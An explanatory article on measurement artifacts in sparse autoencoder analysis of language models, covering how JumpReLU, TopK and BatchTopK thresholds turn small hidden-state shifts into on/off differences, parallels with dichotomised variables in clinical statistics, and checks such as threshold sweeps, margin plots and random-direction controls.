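# Measurement artifacts in sparse autoencoder feature analysis and how to validate features

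## What does it mean for a sparse autoencoder feature to be on or off?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a short list of active features. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, use SAEs mostly on language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector of numbers called the hidden state. Single entries of that vector are hard to interpret because each often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. If that is right, the features lie along overlapping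 directions in the hidden state, and an SAE is an attempt to recover those directions from examples.

An SAE has far more features than the hidden state has entries. The hidden state of Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model has 1,152 entries. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes an open collection that includes SAEs for this model with about 16,000 to one million features, built so that between 10 and 150 are on for a typical token. A feature is one coordinate of the SAE's code. It may not match anything a person would call a concept, which is why McDougall and colleagues prefer the word "latent". *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls a feature "a candidate unit of analysis rather than a guaranteed semantic concept".

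### From hidden state to features and back

Write x for the hidden state. The encoder computes a score for every feature. For feature i it takes the dot product of x with a vector of learned weights wᵢ and adds a learned constant, the bias bᵢ:

aᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ

This score is the pre-activation. An activation function then converts it into the feature's value fᵢ, and sets most features to zero. The feature is on (or "active", or "firing") if fᵢ > 0 and off if fᵢ = 0. The decoder rebuilds the hidden state by adding up one vector per active feature, each scaled by that feature's value:

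x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Here M is the number of features, dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, and c is a constant vector. The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts the weights to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small while keeping few features on, but keeping fewer features on tends to increase the error.

"Off" means only that the feature adds nothing to the reconstructed hidden state. Its pre-activation can still be well above zero, and the hidden state can have a sizable component along the feature's direction.

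The reconstruction error also limits what we can learn from a list of features, because the list omits anything the model computes from the missing part. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 on the rebuilt hidden states. GPT-4's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting the hidden state to zero. Gao and colleagues distrust that measure because zeroing the hidden state does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

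### Where the line between on and off falls

The activation function determines whether a feature is on or off, and SAE designs differ mainly in which one they use. The table shows four activation functions applied to one token with five features, whose pre-activations are 3.0, 1.2, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.8. The numbers are invented for illustration. In practice, each design would also learn its own encoder, so the pre-activations would differ too.

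| Activation function | Rule | Resulting feature values |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | fᵢ = max(0, aᵢ) | 3.0, 1.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0 |
| JumpReLU | fᵢ = aᵢ if aᵢ > θᵢ, otherwise 0 | 3.0, 0, 0.6, 0, 0 (thresholds θᵢ of 1.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| TopK | fᵢ = max(0, aᵢ) if aᵢ is among the token's k largest, otherwise 0 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0, 0 (k = 2) |
| BatchTopK in training | fᵢ = aᵢ if aᵢ is among the n × k largest in a batch of n tokens, otherwise 0 | depends on the other tokens |
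| BatchTopK at inference | fᵢ = aᵢ if aᵢ > θ, otherwise 0, with one θ for all features | 3.0, 1.2, 0.6, 0, 0 (θ = 0.5) |

Early SAEs used ReLU together with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of all feature values. Designers wanted to limit the number of active features, known as L0. But as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, gradient descent cannot minimize this count directly, because almost every small change to the weights leaves it the same. The L1 penalty provides a usable gradient, but it penalizes the size of feature values as well as the number of active features. It therefore pulls a feature's value toward zero even when the feature is plainly present, an effect known as shrinkage.

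ReLU has a second weakness, which *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024), the paper that introduced JumpReLU SAEs, illustrates with a toy figure. A feature's pre-activation can be slightly positive even when the thing it represents is absent from the text. Suppose it is around 3 when the thing is present and anywhere from −1 to 0.5 when it is absent. ReLU lets every absent case above zero through as a weak false positive. Lowering the bias by 0.5 removes the false positives but also lowers every true value by 0.5, so 3 becomes 2.5. A separate threshold at 0.5 removes the same false positives and leaves the 3 unchanged, so it determines whether the feature is on without distorting how strongly it is on.

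JumpReLU learns a separate threshold θᵢ for each feature. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a fixed penalty λ for each active feature. Changing a threshold slightly has no effect on most tokens, so the training procedure estimates the effect from the few tokens whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that, on average, this estimate compares the increase in reconstruction error when borderline tokens lose the feature with the penalty λ removed by switching it off. Training settles on the threshold where the two are equal. No term in the loss refers to meaning, and a different λ or training recipe would generally produce a different threshold. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version used at Anthropic that replaces the count of active features with a smooth penalty and adds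 a small penalty for features that do not fire.

TopK drops the penalty. It keeps the k highest-scoring features for each token and zeroes the rest, which sets the number of active features directly and avoids shrinkage. Gao and colleagues also found signs that TopK produces fewer false positives than ReLU. They described features by short token patterns with wildcards, and these patterns accounted for over 1.5 times as large a share of the activations for TopK features as for ReLU features, with only slightly lower precision.

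With TopK, however, the line between on and off depends on the other features' scores, so it moves from token to token. In the table, if the third feature's score rose from 0.6 to 1.3, the second feature would turn off even though its own score was still 1.2. A TopK feature must also have a positive score to be on, as Huang and colleagues point out. Gao and colleagues had found that this hardly matters, because the k largest scores are almost always positive for reasonable k. But in the smaller SAEs that Huang and colleagues trained on GPT-2, the kth largest score was often negative once k grew, so a feature could be in the top k and still be off.

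Some tokens need more features than others, which a fixed k also doesn't allow for. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore limited the total number of active features across a batch of tokens instead of the number for each token. One of their SAEs turned on a single feature for some tokens and more than 80 for others. But this makes a feature's state on one token depend on the other tokens in the batch, which is a serious problem for a measurement, so BatchTopK switches to a fixed threshold at inference, when the trained SAE is put to use. Bussmann and colleagues set the threshold by taking the smallest positive activation selected in each batch and averaging it over many batches. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) applies the same procedure to held-out batches and gets thresholds between 0.741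 and 0.787. Because the threshold is an average, the cutoff in any one training batch was somewhat above or below it, and a borderline feature can be on during training and off at inference for the same hidden state.

### What researchers read from on-off patterns

One common use of on/off labels is to compare two sets of texts. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran documents through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, with an SAE of 65,536 features. They marked each feature as present or absent in each document and subtracted its firing rate in one set from its rate in the other. They treated the largest differences as hypotheses, which a judge model checked against the texts. They found that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities in a prompt more often than other frontier models, by 20 percentage points. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for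 Model Diffing* (2026) adapts the method to compare two models' answers and counts a feature as present whenever its value exceeds zero, so a barely active feature counts as much as a strongly active one.

The same reading can be used to compare a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fed the same texts to both versions of Gemma 3 1B and read both with one unchanged SAE. After fine-tuning on a language-inference task, the hidden states at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, where 1 means the same direction, while the SAE codes had a similarity of 0.557. Chopra concludes that the SAE reveals changes that the raw comparison hides, arguing that any change in a frozen SAE's output "reflects a genuine representational shift". Freezing the SAE rules out a change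 in the SAE itself, but it doesn't show how much the encoder and its thresholds have magnified a small change in the hidden state.

Some comparisons use a feature's average activation rather than how often it fires. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) ranks the features of GPT-4o by how much their average activation rises after fine-tuning and keeps 1,000 of 2.1 million as candidates. Thresholds still affect this ranking, because each token on which a feature is off counts as a zero in the average. Another way to compare two models is to train a crosscoder, a single dictionary, jointly on the hidden states of both, but this introduces its own artifacts.

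Researchers usually label what a feature stands for by having a language model read the passages that activate it most strongly and describe what they have in common, a method *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) summarizes. Because these passages are far above the threshold, the label may fit poorly when the margin (the pre-activation minus the threshold) is close to zero, where the feature is most likely to flip between on and off. Jiang and colleagues instead labeled features from ten random activating phrases and ten random non-activating ones, so weaker activations can also influence the label.

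### Three claims in one reported difference

Suppose a study reports that a feature labeled "legal language" fires on 30% of the prompts in one set and 10% in another. A reader might conclude that the hidden states differ along this feature's direction, that the model uses that difference in producing its output, and that "legal language" describes the difference correctly. Any of these conclusions can be false while another is true. The firing rates are direct evidence only about the hidden states, and even that inference is uncertain. With JumpReLU, a switch from on to off shows that the pre-activation moved, though possibly only slightly, and with TopK it may not have moved at all.

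An artifact is a difference produced by the measuring instrument that isn't in the thing being measured, at least not in the reported form or size. Here, the instrument is the SAE, its thresholds, and the procedure that selects and labels its features.

Different tests support different conclusions. Held-out data are examples that played no part in finding the feature or choosing the test. They guard against gaps that arise by chance when someone searches thousands of features, but a gap caused by the threshold can recur reliably on new data. Ablation removes a feature's contribution, fᵢdᵢ, from the hidden state, while steering adds a multiple of the decoder direction dᵢ to it. Both tests measure the resulting change in the model's output. Shi and colleagues distinguish six finer levels of claim, from "some decoder can read this from the hidden state" to an account that predicts what the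 model will do under untried interventions. They caution that a claim at one level does not necessarily imply the claim at the level before it.

There is direct evidence that models do not always use the features that fire selectively. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) ablates ten features that fire selectively on personal names. The most selective features tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56. Ten features are too few to be confident even of the sign, but the result does not support treating selectivity as importance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the hidden state whether a statement is true. The features whose directions best matched the probe were not the ones that most affected the model's own True/False answers, and ablating features that mattered only to the probe mainly changed the probe's output.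 Selecting features by their activations as well as their directions found substantially more of the ones that affected the model's answers. These probe results all come from a single task.

A feature's label can be wrong even when the hidden states differ. Several research groups had identified "reasoning features" by looking for features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, took features chosen this way and inserted a few of the tokens that activated them most strongly into text with no reasoning in it. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the features activated. The features did respond differently to the two kinds of text, but for many of them a label naming a word such as "wait" would have been more accurate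 than "reasoning". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, note that a description can also correctly predict when a feature fires on held-out text "without confirming the feature's causal role", so passing a predictive test does not show that the model uses the feature.

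## How does a threshold turn a small change into an on-off difference?

A feature's on/off label records only which side of the threshold its pre-activation fell on, not how far away it was. Two hidden states can therefore get opposite labels even if they are nearly identical, or the same label even if they are very different.

### The flip condition

Take feature i of a JumpReLU SAE. Its margin at hidden state x is

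mᵢ(x) = wᵢ · x + bᵢ − θᵢ

and the feature is on when this is positive. Now let the hidden state change from x to x + δ. The weights, bias and threshold stay fixed, so

mᵢ(x + δ) = mᵢ(x) + wᵢ · δ

The feature flips when these two margins fall on opposite sides of zero. An active feature with a margin of 0.1 turns off if the change lowers its pre-activation by 0.1 or more, and an inactive one with a margin of −0.1 turns on if the change raises it by more than 0.1. The algebra is the same whether δ comes from a reworded sentence, a different prompt, or fine-tuning of the model.

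Only the part of δ along the encoder direction wᵢ can affect the feature, so a change perpendicular to wᵢ has no effect, however large it is. The shortest change that can bring a feature to its threshold is parallel to wᵢ and has length |mᵢ| / ‖wᵢ‖. This length is easier to interpret than the margin because the scale of the pre-activations is arbitrary. As Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out, one can shrink the encoder's parameters and enlarge the decoder's to match without changing the reconstruction or the number of active features.

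Huang and colleagues use the condition to calculate the probability that a feature turns off. Suppose paraphrasing a text changes a feature's margin by a normally distributed amount with mean μ and standard deviation σ. An active feature with margin m then turns off with probability Φ((−m − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With μ = 0 and σ = 0.1, a feature with a margin of 0.1 turns off 16% of the time, and one with a margin of 0.5 turns off less than once in a million times. Real margins do not change so uniformly, but a public JumpReLU SAE showed the predicted trend, with the drop rate falling from 62% for the features nearest their thresholds to 1.5% for the farthest.

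The activation function determines how a feature's value changes at the threshold. With ReLU, the value rises continuously from zero, so a feature that has just turned on adds almost nothing to the reconstruction, even though its label has changed from off to on. With JumpReLU, the value jumps from zero to the threshold. If the threshold is 2.0, a pre-activation of 1.999 gives an output of 0, and a pre-activation of 2.001 gives 2.001. A trained BatchTopK SAE has the same jump at its single fixed threshold.

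In a TopK SAE, the score to beat belongs to another feature. Huang and colleagues define the margin there as the feature's own pre-activation minus the kth largest pre-activation among all the other features. If feature j holds that place both before and after the change, the margin changes by

(wᵢ − wⱼ) · δ

so a change at right angles to wᵢ can still turn feature i off by raising feature j. In the earlier example of a feature that scored 1.2 and turned off when its rival rose from 0.6 to 1.3, the margin fell from 0.6 to −0.1. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, note that this is built into the design: with a fixed number of places, each new feature forces another one out. If one set of texts contains an extra topic, a TopK SAE will therefore report that something else has gone missing.

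The scores just above and below the cutoff can be nearly equal. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) found a median difference of 0.0001 between the 256th and 257th scores in a TopK SAE that selects 256 of its 2,048 features per token. They also trained SAEs that add random noise to the scores before selecting features, and ran each token through twice. At the lowest noise level they could set, a standard deviation of about 0.05, the share of features selected on either pass that were selected on both was 29% for TopK, 21% for BatchTopK and 71% for JumpReLU. Two random selections would give about 7%. These SAEs were trained on activations from a one-layer language model and keep one feature in eight active, which is far denser than usual and crowds the scores near the cutoff. The ranking of the three designs may carry over to larger models better than the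 percentages.

### The same shift with two different spreads

Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 2.0, and we measure its pre-activations under two conditions, such as two kinds of prompt. The pre-activations are normally distributed, with a mean of 1.9 in condition A and 2.1 in condition B. Both conditions have the same spread, and the table compares a wide spread with a narrow one.

| | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 0.05 |
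|---|---|---|
| Mean pre-activation, A and B | 1.9 and 2.1 | 1.9 and 2.1 |
| Firing rate, A and B | 42% and 58% | 2% and 98% |
| Mean JumpReLU output, A and B | 0.99 and 1.41 | 0.046 and 2.05 |
| Ratio of mean outputs, B to A | 1.4 | 45 |

Suppose a feature's pre-activation is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the feature fires when the pre-activation exceeds a threshold θ. Let z = (μ − θ)/σ. The firing rate is Φ(z), and the mean output is μΦ(z) + σφ(z), where Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution function and density.

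The shift is 0.2 in both columns. With the narrow spread, nearly every token in A sits just below the threshold, so the shift carries almost all of them over it. With the wide spread, most tokens are too far from the threshold for the shift to carry them across. For any distribution, a small shift changes the firing rate by roughly the size of the shift times the density of pre-activations at the threshold. The jump then magnifies the change in the output, so with the narrow spread the mean output rises by 2.01, ten times as much as the mean pre-activation.

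The 45-fold ratio is a poor guide to the size of the change because one of the two numbers is close to zero. A ReLU feature whose bias is lower by 2.0 would have exactly the same firing rates, but its mean outputs would be 0.0004 and 0.1004, a ratio of more than 200 for a difference of only 0.1.

Suppose each hidden state has a norm (length) of 100, the encoder direction has length 1, and the shift lies entirely along that direction. The shift then turns the hidden state by at most 0.11 degrees, and its cosine similarity with the original stays above 0.99999. A researcher comparing hidden states by cosine similarity would report no change, while one comparing firing rates would report a feature that is nearly absent in A and nearly always present in B.

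A shift of 0.2 is tiny next to a norm of 100, but with the narrow spread it is four standard deviations. The difference is therefore real and consistent, and the pre-activation alone is enough to distinguish the two conditions almost perfectly. It is still a mistake to read 2% and 98% as absence and presence, because the typical scores behind those figures are 1.9 and 2.1.

### Large changes that stay on one side

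A threshold can also hide a large change. For example, the threshold might stay at 2.0 and the standard deviation at 0.05, while the mean pre-activation is −4.0 in A and 1.0 in B. The shift is now 5.0, twenty-five times larger than before, but the feature fires on no tokens in either condition, so its output is always zero. If the means are instead 4.0 and 9.0, both above the threshold, the feature fires on every token in both conditions. The change then shows up in the mean output but not in the count of active tokens.

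Ranking features by their difference in firing rate therefore puts the shift from 1.9 to 2.1 near the top and the shift from −4.0 to 1.0 at the bottom. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* describes the same loss of information in another field, where researchers who cut a scale in two treat different scores on the same side of the cut as equal, which adds measurement error and tends to weaken the relationships they are looking for.

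Negative scores are a special case, because ordinary SAEs cannot output them. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scale from "pressure too low" to "pressure too high". An SAE whose features can only be positive needs two features to cover this scale. If it has learned only one, its output doesn't show movement toward the other end. The paper's alternative lets a feature take negative values, though it also outputs zero across a band of weak scores. Even so, a strongly negative score rarely means the opposite of the feature's label. In a blinded audit, Wieciech and colleagues seldom found that the two sides of a feature had opposite meanings that could be named, either in their own design or in the ones they compared it with.

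### What a cut through a continuous score costs

Medical statisticians have argued about this problem for decades. Many clinical trials measure something continuous, such as blood pressure, and then label patients "responders" or "non-responders" depending on whether they improved by more than a set amount. A firing rate summarizes tokens in the same way, by counting how many have an activation above a threshold.

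Applying a threshold reduces statistical power. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, equate a split at the median with discarding a third of the data. Snapinn and Jiang (2007), in *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect*, calculate sample sizes for two normal distributions and a cutoff, the same setup as the worked example. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with 90% power, a comparison of means needs 526 subjects per group. A comparison of rates needs 827 if the cutoff lies midway between the two means, and 4,053 if it lies two standard deviations from that midpoint. By the same calculation, detecting the shift in the wide-spread case above takes about 130 tokens per condition from pre-activations and about 210 from firing rates, even with the threshold in the best possible place. Most SAE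 features are off on nearly all tokens, so their thresholds usually sit far out in the tail, where more power is lost. However, SAE researchers can often make up the loss by running more text, which is easier than recruiting more patients.

More data does not correct a mistaken interpretation. *Disappointing dichotomies* (Senn, 2003) points out that every patient in a trial could benefit equally, while measurement error alone pushes some past the cutoff and leaves others short of it. Similarly, in the worked example, adding 0.2 to every pre-activation in condition A with the wide spread switches on 16% of the tokens. The change affects all tokens equally, but only these were within 0.2 below the threshold. *Clinical trials and the response rate illusion* (2007) makes the general point that a difference in response rates measures how many people a treatment pushed over a criterion, not how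 many improved, so a small average improvement can produce a large difference in rates.

Firing rates can differ even when average pre-activations are the same. Snapinn and Jiang describe two groups with the same mean and different variances, where the more variable group has more responders. In the table above, with a mean of 1.9, the feature fires on 2% of tokens if the standard deviation is 0.05 and on 42% if it is 0.5. Two sets of texts could therefore differ by 40 percentage points on this feature, perhaps just because one set is more varied than the other.

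These critics accept some cutoffs. Senn concedes that "cured" and "not cured" may be the only sensible outcomes in some trials of treatments for infection. Snapinn and Jiang see a case for response rates when doctors use the cutoff to decide whether to admit or operate on a patient. In both cases, the cutoff has consequences outside the analysis. An SAE threshold usually has none, because the language model computes its next layer from the hidden state, not from the SAE's output. The model may have thresholds of its own, but SAE training doesn't guarantee that the SAE's thresholds match them.

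Neuroscientists sort cells in the visual cortex into "simple" and "complex" types using a modulation ratio computed from each cell's response to a stimulus. *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex* reports a simulation in which this ratio forms two clusters when computed from the cells' spikes, as it does in real animals, but only one when computed from the voltage across the cell membrane. A neuron spikes when that voltage crosses a threshold, so the two groups can arise from one continuous population. This division is part of how the brain works, because spikes are mostly what one cell passes on to the next, whereas the division in an SAE comes from the tool used to measure the model.

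### Checks that expose the threshold's contribution

The simplest check is to compare pre-activations instead of outputs. This requires no extra computation, because the SAE already computes the pre-activations. In the worked example, their means are 1.9 and 2.1 whatever the spread. Means can hide a difference in variance, so it is better to plot the whole distribution for each condition. Snapinn and Jiang recommend cumulative curves, which show the share of cases at or below each score. The horizontal distance between the two curves is the size of the shift, and the vertical distance at the threshold is the difference in firing rates. For a TopK SAE, the cutoff needs its own plot.

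Bolik and colleagues ran a version of this check. They found that many of an SAE's active features on a noun such as "shovel" switched off when an adjective was added before it, as in "yellow shovel". Some of these features had been on at earlier layers of the model when read with the same SAE. At the noun, about 80% of that group had pre-activations between −θ and θ, and only a few were below −θ. So the adjective had mostly weakened these features rather than driven them strongly negative. But that range includes both scores just below the threshold and scores of zero, so reporting the margins is necessary to distinguish features that were still close to the threshold from features that were no longer present.

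In the worked example, the average margin is −0.1 in A and +0.1 in B. With the narrow spread, 98% of the tokens in each condition lie within 0.2 of the threshold, so a small change in the margin could flip nearly any on/off label. With the wide spread, 30% of the tokens lie that close. The encoder direction has length 1, so these margins are also distances in hidden-state space, and 0.1 is a thousandth of the hidden state's norm. A margin is hard to interpret without a reference scale like this, and Huang and colleagues use their cutoff for a "near" margin only to compare examples within the same SAE.

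A threshold sweep recomputes the firing rates as if the threshold had been somewhat lower or higher.

| Threshold | A and B, standard deviation 0.5 | A and B, standard deviation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 58% and 73% | 98% and 100% |
| 1.9 | 50% and 66% | 50% and 100% |
| 2.0 | 42% and 58% | 2% and 98% |
| 2.1 | 34% and 50% | 0% and 50% |
| 2.2 | 27% and 42% | 0% and 2% |

With the narrow spread, the gap shrinks from 95 percentage points to 2 when the threshold moves by a tenth in either direction. With the wide spread, the gap is modest but depends little on the exact threshold, staying at around 15 points throughout. For a feature with means of 0 and 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the gap exceeds 99 points at every threshold from 1.5 to 4.5. If a reported difference survives only within a narrow range of thresholds, it reflects where training happened to put the threshold. Researchers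 should fix the range of the sweep in advance and report the results for all of it. Altman and Royston warn that researchers who try several cutoffs and keep the most convincing one will overestimate the difference and run a high risk of a spurious finding.

These checks don't test whether the feature responds to this particular change or would respond to any change of the same size. You can find out by adding a random vector as long as the real change to every hidden state in A, recomputing the firing rate, and repeating with many such vectors. In a hidden state with 1,152 entries, as in Gemma 3 1B, a random vector's component along any one direction has a standard deviation of about 1/34 of the vector's length, or 0.006 for a vector of length 0.2. With the narrow spread, adding such a vector typically changes the firing rate by less than one percentage point, while the real shift takes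 it from 2% to 98%, so the feature's response is specific to the direction of the change.

The example is an easy case because the whole shift lies along the encoder direction. When two real sets of texts differ, most of the difference usually lies in other directions. Suppose the full change has length 7, of which only 0.2 lies along the encoder direction. The cosine similarity with the original hidden state is still about 0.998. But a random vector of length 7 typically moves the pre-activation by about 0.2, and roughly one in six raises it by at least that much, which is enough to reproduce the jump from 2% to 98%. The same firing rates are therefore now weak evidence that the change has anything to do with this feature. Random vectors are also a lenient control, since hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. A stricter control uses the differences between hidden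 states from pairs of ordinary texts, rescaled to the same length.

The last check bypasses the SAE by training a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, to tell the two conditions apart from the raw hidden states and measuring its accuracy on examples it has not seen. If the conditions differ only by the 0.2 shift and the other directions carry no extra information, the best possible accuracy is 98% with the narrow spread and 58% with the wide one. An accuracy of 98% confirms that the difference exists in the hidden state and that the threshold did not create it. High accuracy does not show that this feature carries the difference, however, because the classifier can use every direction at once. A second classifier, trained on the feature's pre-activation alone, provides an accuracy to compare with the first.

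Comparing the on/off labels with the model's raw vectors also shows whether the labels add anything. Bolik and colleagues grouped words into categories such as birds, once by the overlap between their sets of active features and once by the cosine similarity of their raw vectors. The active features matched human categories no better than the raw vectors did, and often somewhat worse.

### When "off" is the right reading

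Thresholds are useful because features overlap, so a feature's pre-activation picks up traces of other things in the text. JumpReLU's threshold exists largely to screen out these weak scores. If two encoder directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.1, a change of 2.0 along one raises the other's pre-activation by 0.2. An unrelated topic could therefore cause the entire 0.2 shift in the worked example.

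An on-off label is more reliable the further the pre-activation is from the threshold. Suppose that whatever a feature represents is present on about one token in 400. The pre-activation averages 3.0 when it is present and 0 when it is absent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. A pre-activation of 1.5 is halfway between the two averages, but "off" is clearly the right label because absent tokens are so much more common that the chance of presence is only about 0.25%. That chance rises to 23% at 1.9, 50% at 2.0, 77% at 2.1 and 99.75% at 2.5. A threshold of 2.0 therefore gives the best available guess for every token, and for most tokens the guess is nearly certain. Treating every positive pre-activation as a trace of the feature would be much worse. But tokens with a 0.25% chance and tokens with a 23% chance are both labeled "off", and we can distinguish them only by how far their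 pre-activations are from the threshold.

The jump has a rationale too. *AbsTopK* (2025) shows that JumpReLU and TopK follow from penalizing the number of active features, in the sense that each is the exact solution to a small optimization problem. For a single feature with pre-activation a, the problem is to choose the value f that minimizes

½(f − a)² + λ · [1 if f ≠ 0, otherwise 0]

Setting f to zero gives a loss of a²/2. Any other value gives a loss of at least λ, with the minimum at f = a. The best choice is therefore to keep the full pre-activation a when it exceeds √(2λ) and output zero otherwise, which is JumpReLU with a threshold of √(2λ). Penalizing the size of f instead would subtract a constant from every pre-activation that isn't set to zero, which removes the jump but brings back shrinkage.

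By the same calculation, the two options have nearly equal loss near the threshold. A threshold of 2.0 corresponds to λ = 2. At a pre-activation of 1.9, the loss is 1.805 with the feature off and 2 with it on. At 2.1, the loss is 2.205 with the feature off and still 2 with it on. The right decision lowers the loss by only about 0.2 in each case, yet the output changes from 0 to 2.1. An SAE that made the wrong choice on both tokens would have almost the same loss, but a researcher reading its labels would draw the opposite conclusion.

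Real encoders also fall short of this ideal. *AbsTopK* describes an SAE's encoder as one step of an iterative method for finding sparse codes, with extra learned parameters to reduce the resulting error. The full method would repeat the step, each time scoring only what the current features leave unexplained, so it could discount a weak score that another feature already accounts for. A one-step encoder has to screen out interference mainly with its learned weights and a fixed cutoff. The cutoff depends on how many active features the designers aimed for, and *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an SAE trained with the wrong number learns incorrect features. Even a wide margin then offers no protection, because the encoder measures it along the wrong direction.

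## How often do features sit near the threshold?

A small change in the hidden state can flip a feature only if the feature was already close to its threshold. Paraphrases give the most direct evidence of how often that happens. If two texts mean the same thing, a feature that stands for part of the meaning should be on for both. Huang and colleagues measure this as feature sensitivity:

Sᵢ = P(feature i is on for x′, given that it is on for x)

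where x is a source text and x′ is a random paraphrase of it. A feature with a sensitivity of 0.6 turns off in 40% of the paraphrases of texts that activate it.

The researchers trained TopK SAEs on 10 million hidden states from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. GPT-4o rewrote short texts in different words and sentence structures, and the researchers checked by hand that the meaning had stayed the same. In an SAE with 12,288 features and k = 128, features that fire on at least half of all hidden states had a sensitivity of 0.956, compared with only 0.585 for "rare" features, which fire on 0.5% to 5%. About three-quarters of the features that ever fired did so on less than 0.5% of hidden states, and the averages exclude them because they had too few examples.

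A paraphrase does not match its source token by token, so Huang and colleagues averaged the hidden states of each text and ran the SAE on the average. A pre-activation is a weighted sum plus a constant, so the pre-activation of the averaged hidden state equals the average of the tokens' pre-activations. If a feature's pre-activation is 6 on one token and 0 on the other 29, its average is 0.2. Averaging therefore pushes features that respond to a single word toward the cutoff or below it, and the results may not carry over to single tokens, which the SAE was trained on.

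Sensitivity also needs a baseline. In a supplementary test, when a rare feature was on for a source text, it was also on for that text's paraphrase 69% of the time and for a paraphrase of a different text 45% of the time. Only the difference of 24 percentage points is specific to the text's content. The 45% rate is surprisingly high for features that fire on at most 5% of hidden states, which suggests that averaged hidden states resemble one another much more than single tokens do.

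### How margins are distributed

The clearest data on the margins come from the public JumpReLU SAE mentioned earlier, which covers layer 14 of Gemma 2 9B. Huang and colleagues ran 148 pairs of texts through it and recorded 9,174 cases where a feature was on for the source text, about 62 per pair.

| Margin on the source text | Share of active features | Share that turned off | Mean margin, source and paraphrase |
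|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.196 | 10% | 61.8% | 0.10 and −0.34 |
| 0.196 to 0.546 | 15% | 48.5% | 0.37 and −0.02 |
| 0.546 to 1.411 | 25% | 28.6% | 0.94 and 0.54 |
| 1.411 to 3.131 | 25% | 11.3% | 2.13 and 1.68 |
| 3.131 to 7.584 | 15% | 3.8% | 4.70 and 3.95 |
| Above 7.584 | 10% | 1.5% | 16.46 and 15.50 |

Together, the rows imply that a paraphrase turned off about 15 of the 62 active features (24%). The quarter of features nearest their thresholds accounted for 56% of these losses.

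The mean margin fell in every row. The turn-off rate in the first row is 62%, but a feature right at its threshold would turn off only about half the time if paraphrasing raised scores as often as it lowered them. The likely reason is selection. The table includes a case only if the feature was on for the source text, and some features were on partly because of that text's exact wording. Paraphrasing tends to bring the score back toward its usual level, an effect called regression to the mean.

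Sensitivity also leaves out features that the paraphrase turns on. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports both the share of the original active features that turned off and the share of the new active set that had just turned on. In its tests, changing a prompt's context or wrapper altered the active set more than local edits did.

The trend is even steeper in the GPT-2 SAEs. Huang and colleagues sorted features into eight equal groups by their margin over the TopK cutoff, which keeps only the top 128 features. The drop rate fell from 94.1% in the group nearest the cutoff to 0.6% in the farthest. In the nearest group, the average rank went from 120 on the source to 156 on the paraphrase.

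However, the 94.1% drop rate probably includes features that were never active. The eight groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of 295 pairs, so they seem to include every feature in the top k. Some of those features had negative scores and were therefore never active.

They also computed an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen feature that dropped had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen one that stayed. A value of 0.5 would mean that margins don't predict which features drop. The AUROC was 0.728 at layer 8 and between 0.747 and 0.850 at six other layers. The eight drop rates would imply an AUROC of about 0.90 at layer 8, so the two results can't come from the same set of cases. The reported AUROC is safer to rely on, and by that measure margins are still informative at every layer tested.

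### Why more active features can mean less stable ones

Larger SAEs usually have both more features and a larger k. To separate their effects, Huang and colleagues trained three SAEs for each of nine combinations of width and k. Averaged over the widths, rare-feature sensitivity fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.591 at k = 64 and 0.497 at k = 128. Width made almost no difference. Averaged over k, sensitivity was 0.575 at 3,072 features, 0.589 at 6,144 and 0.570 at 12,288. The reconstruction error of the widest SAEs fell from 1.35 to 0.89 as k grew, so choosing k by reconstruction error alone would give less stable features.

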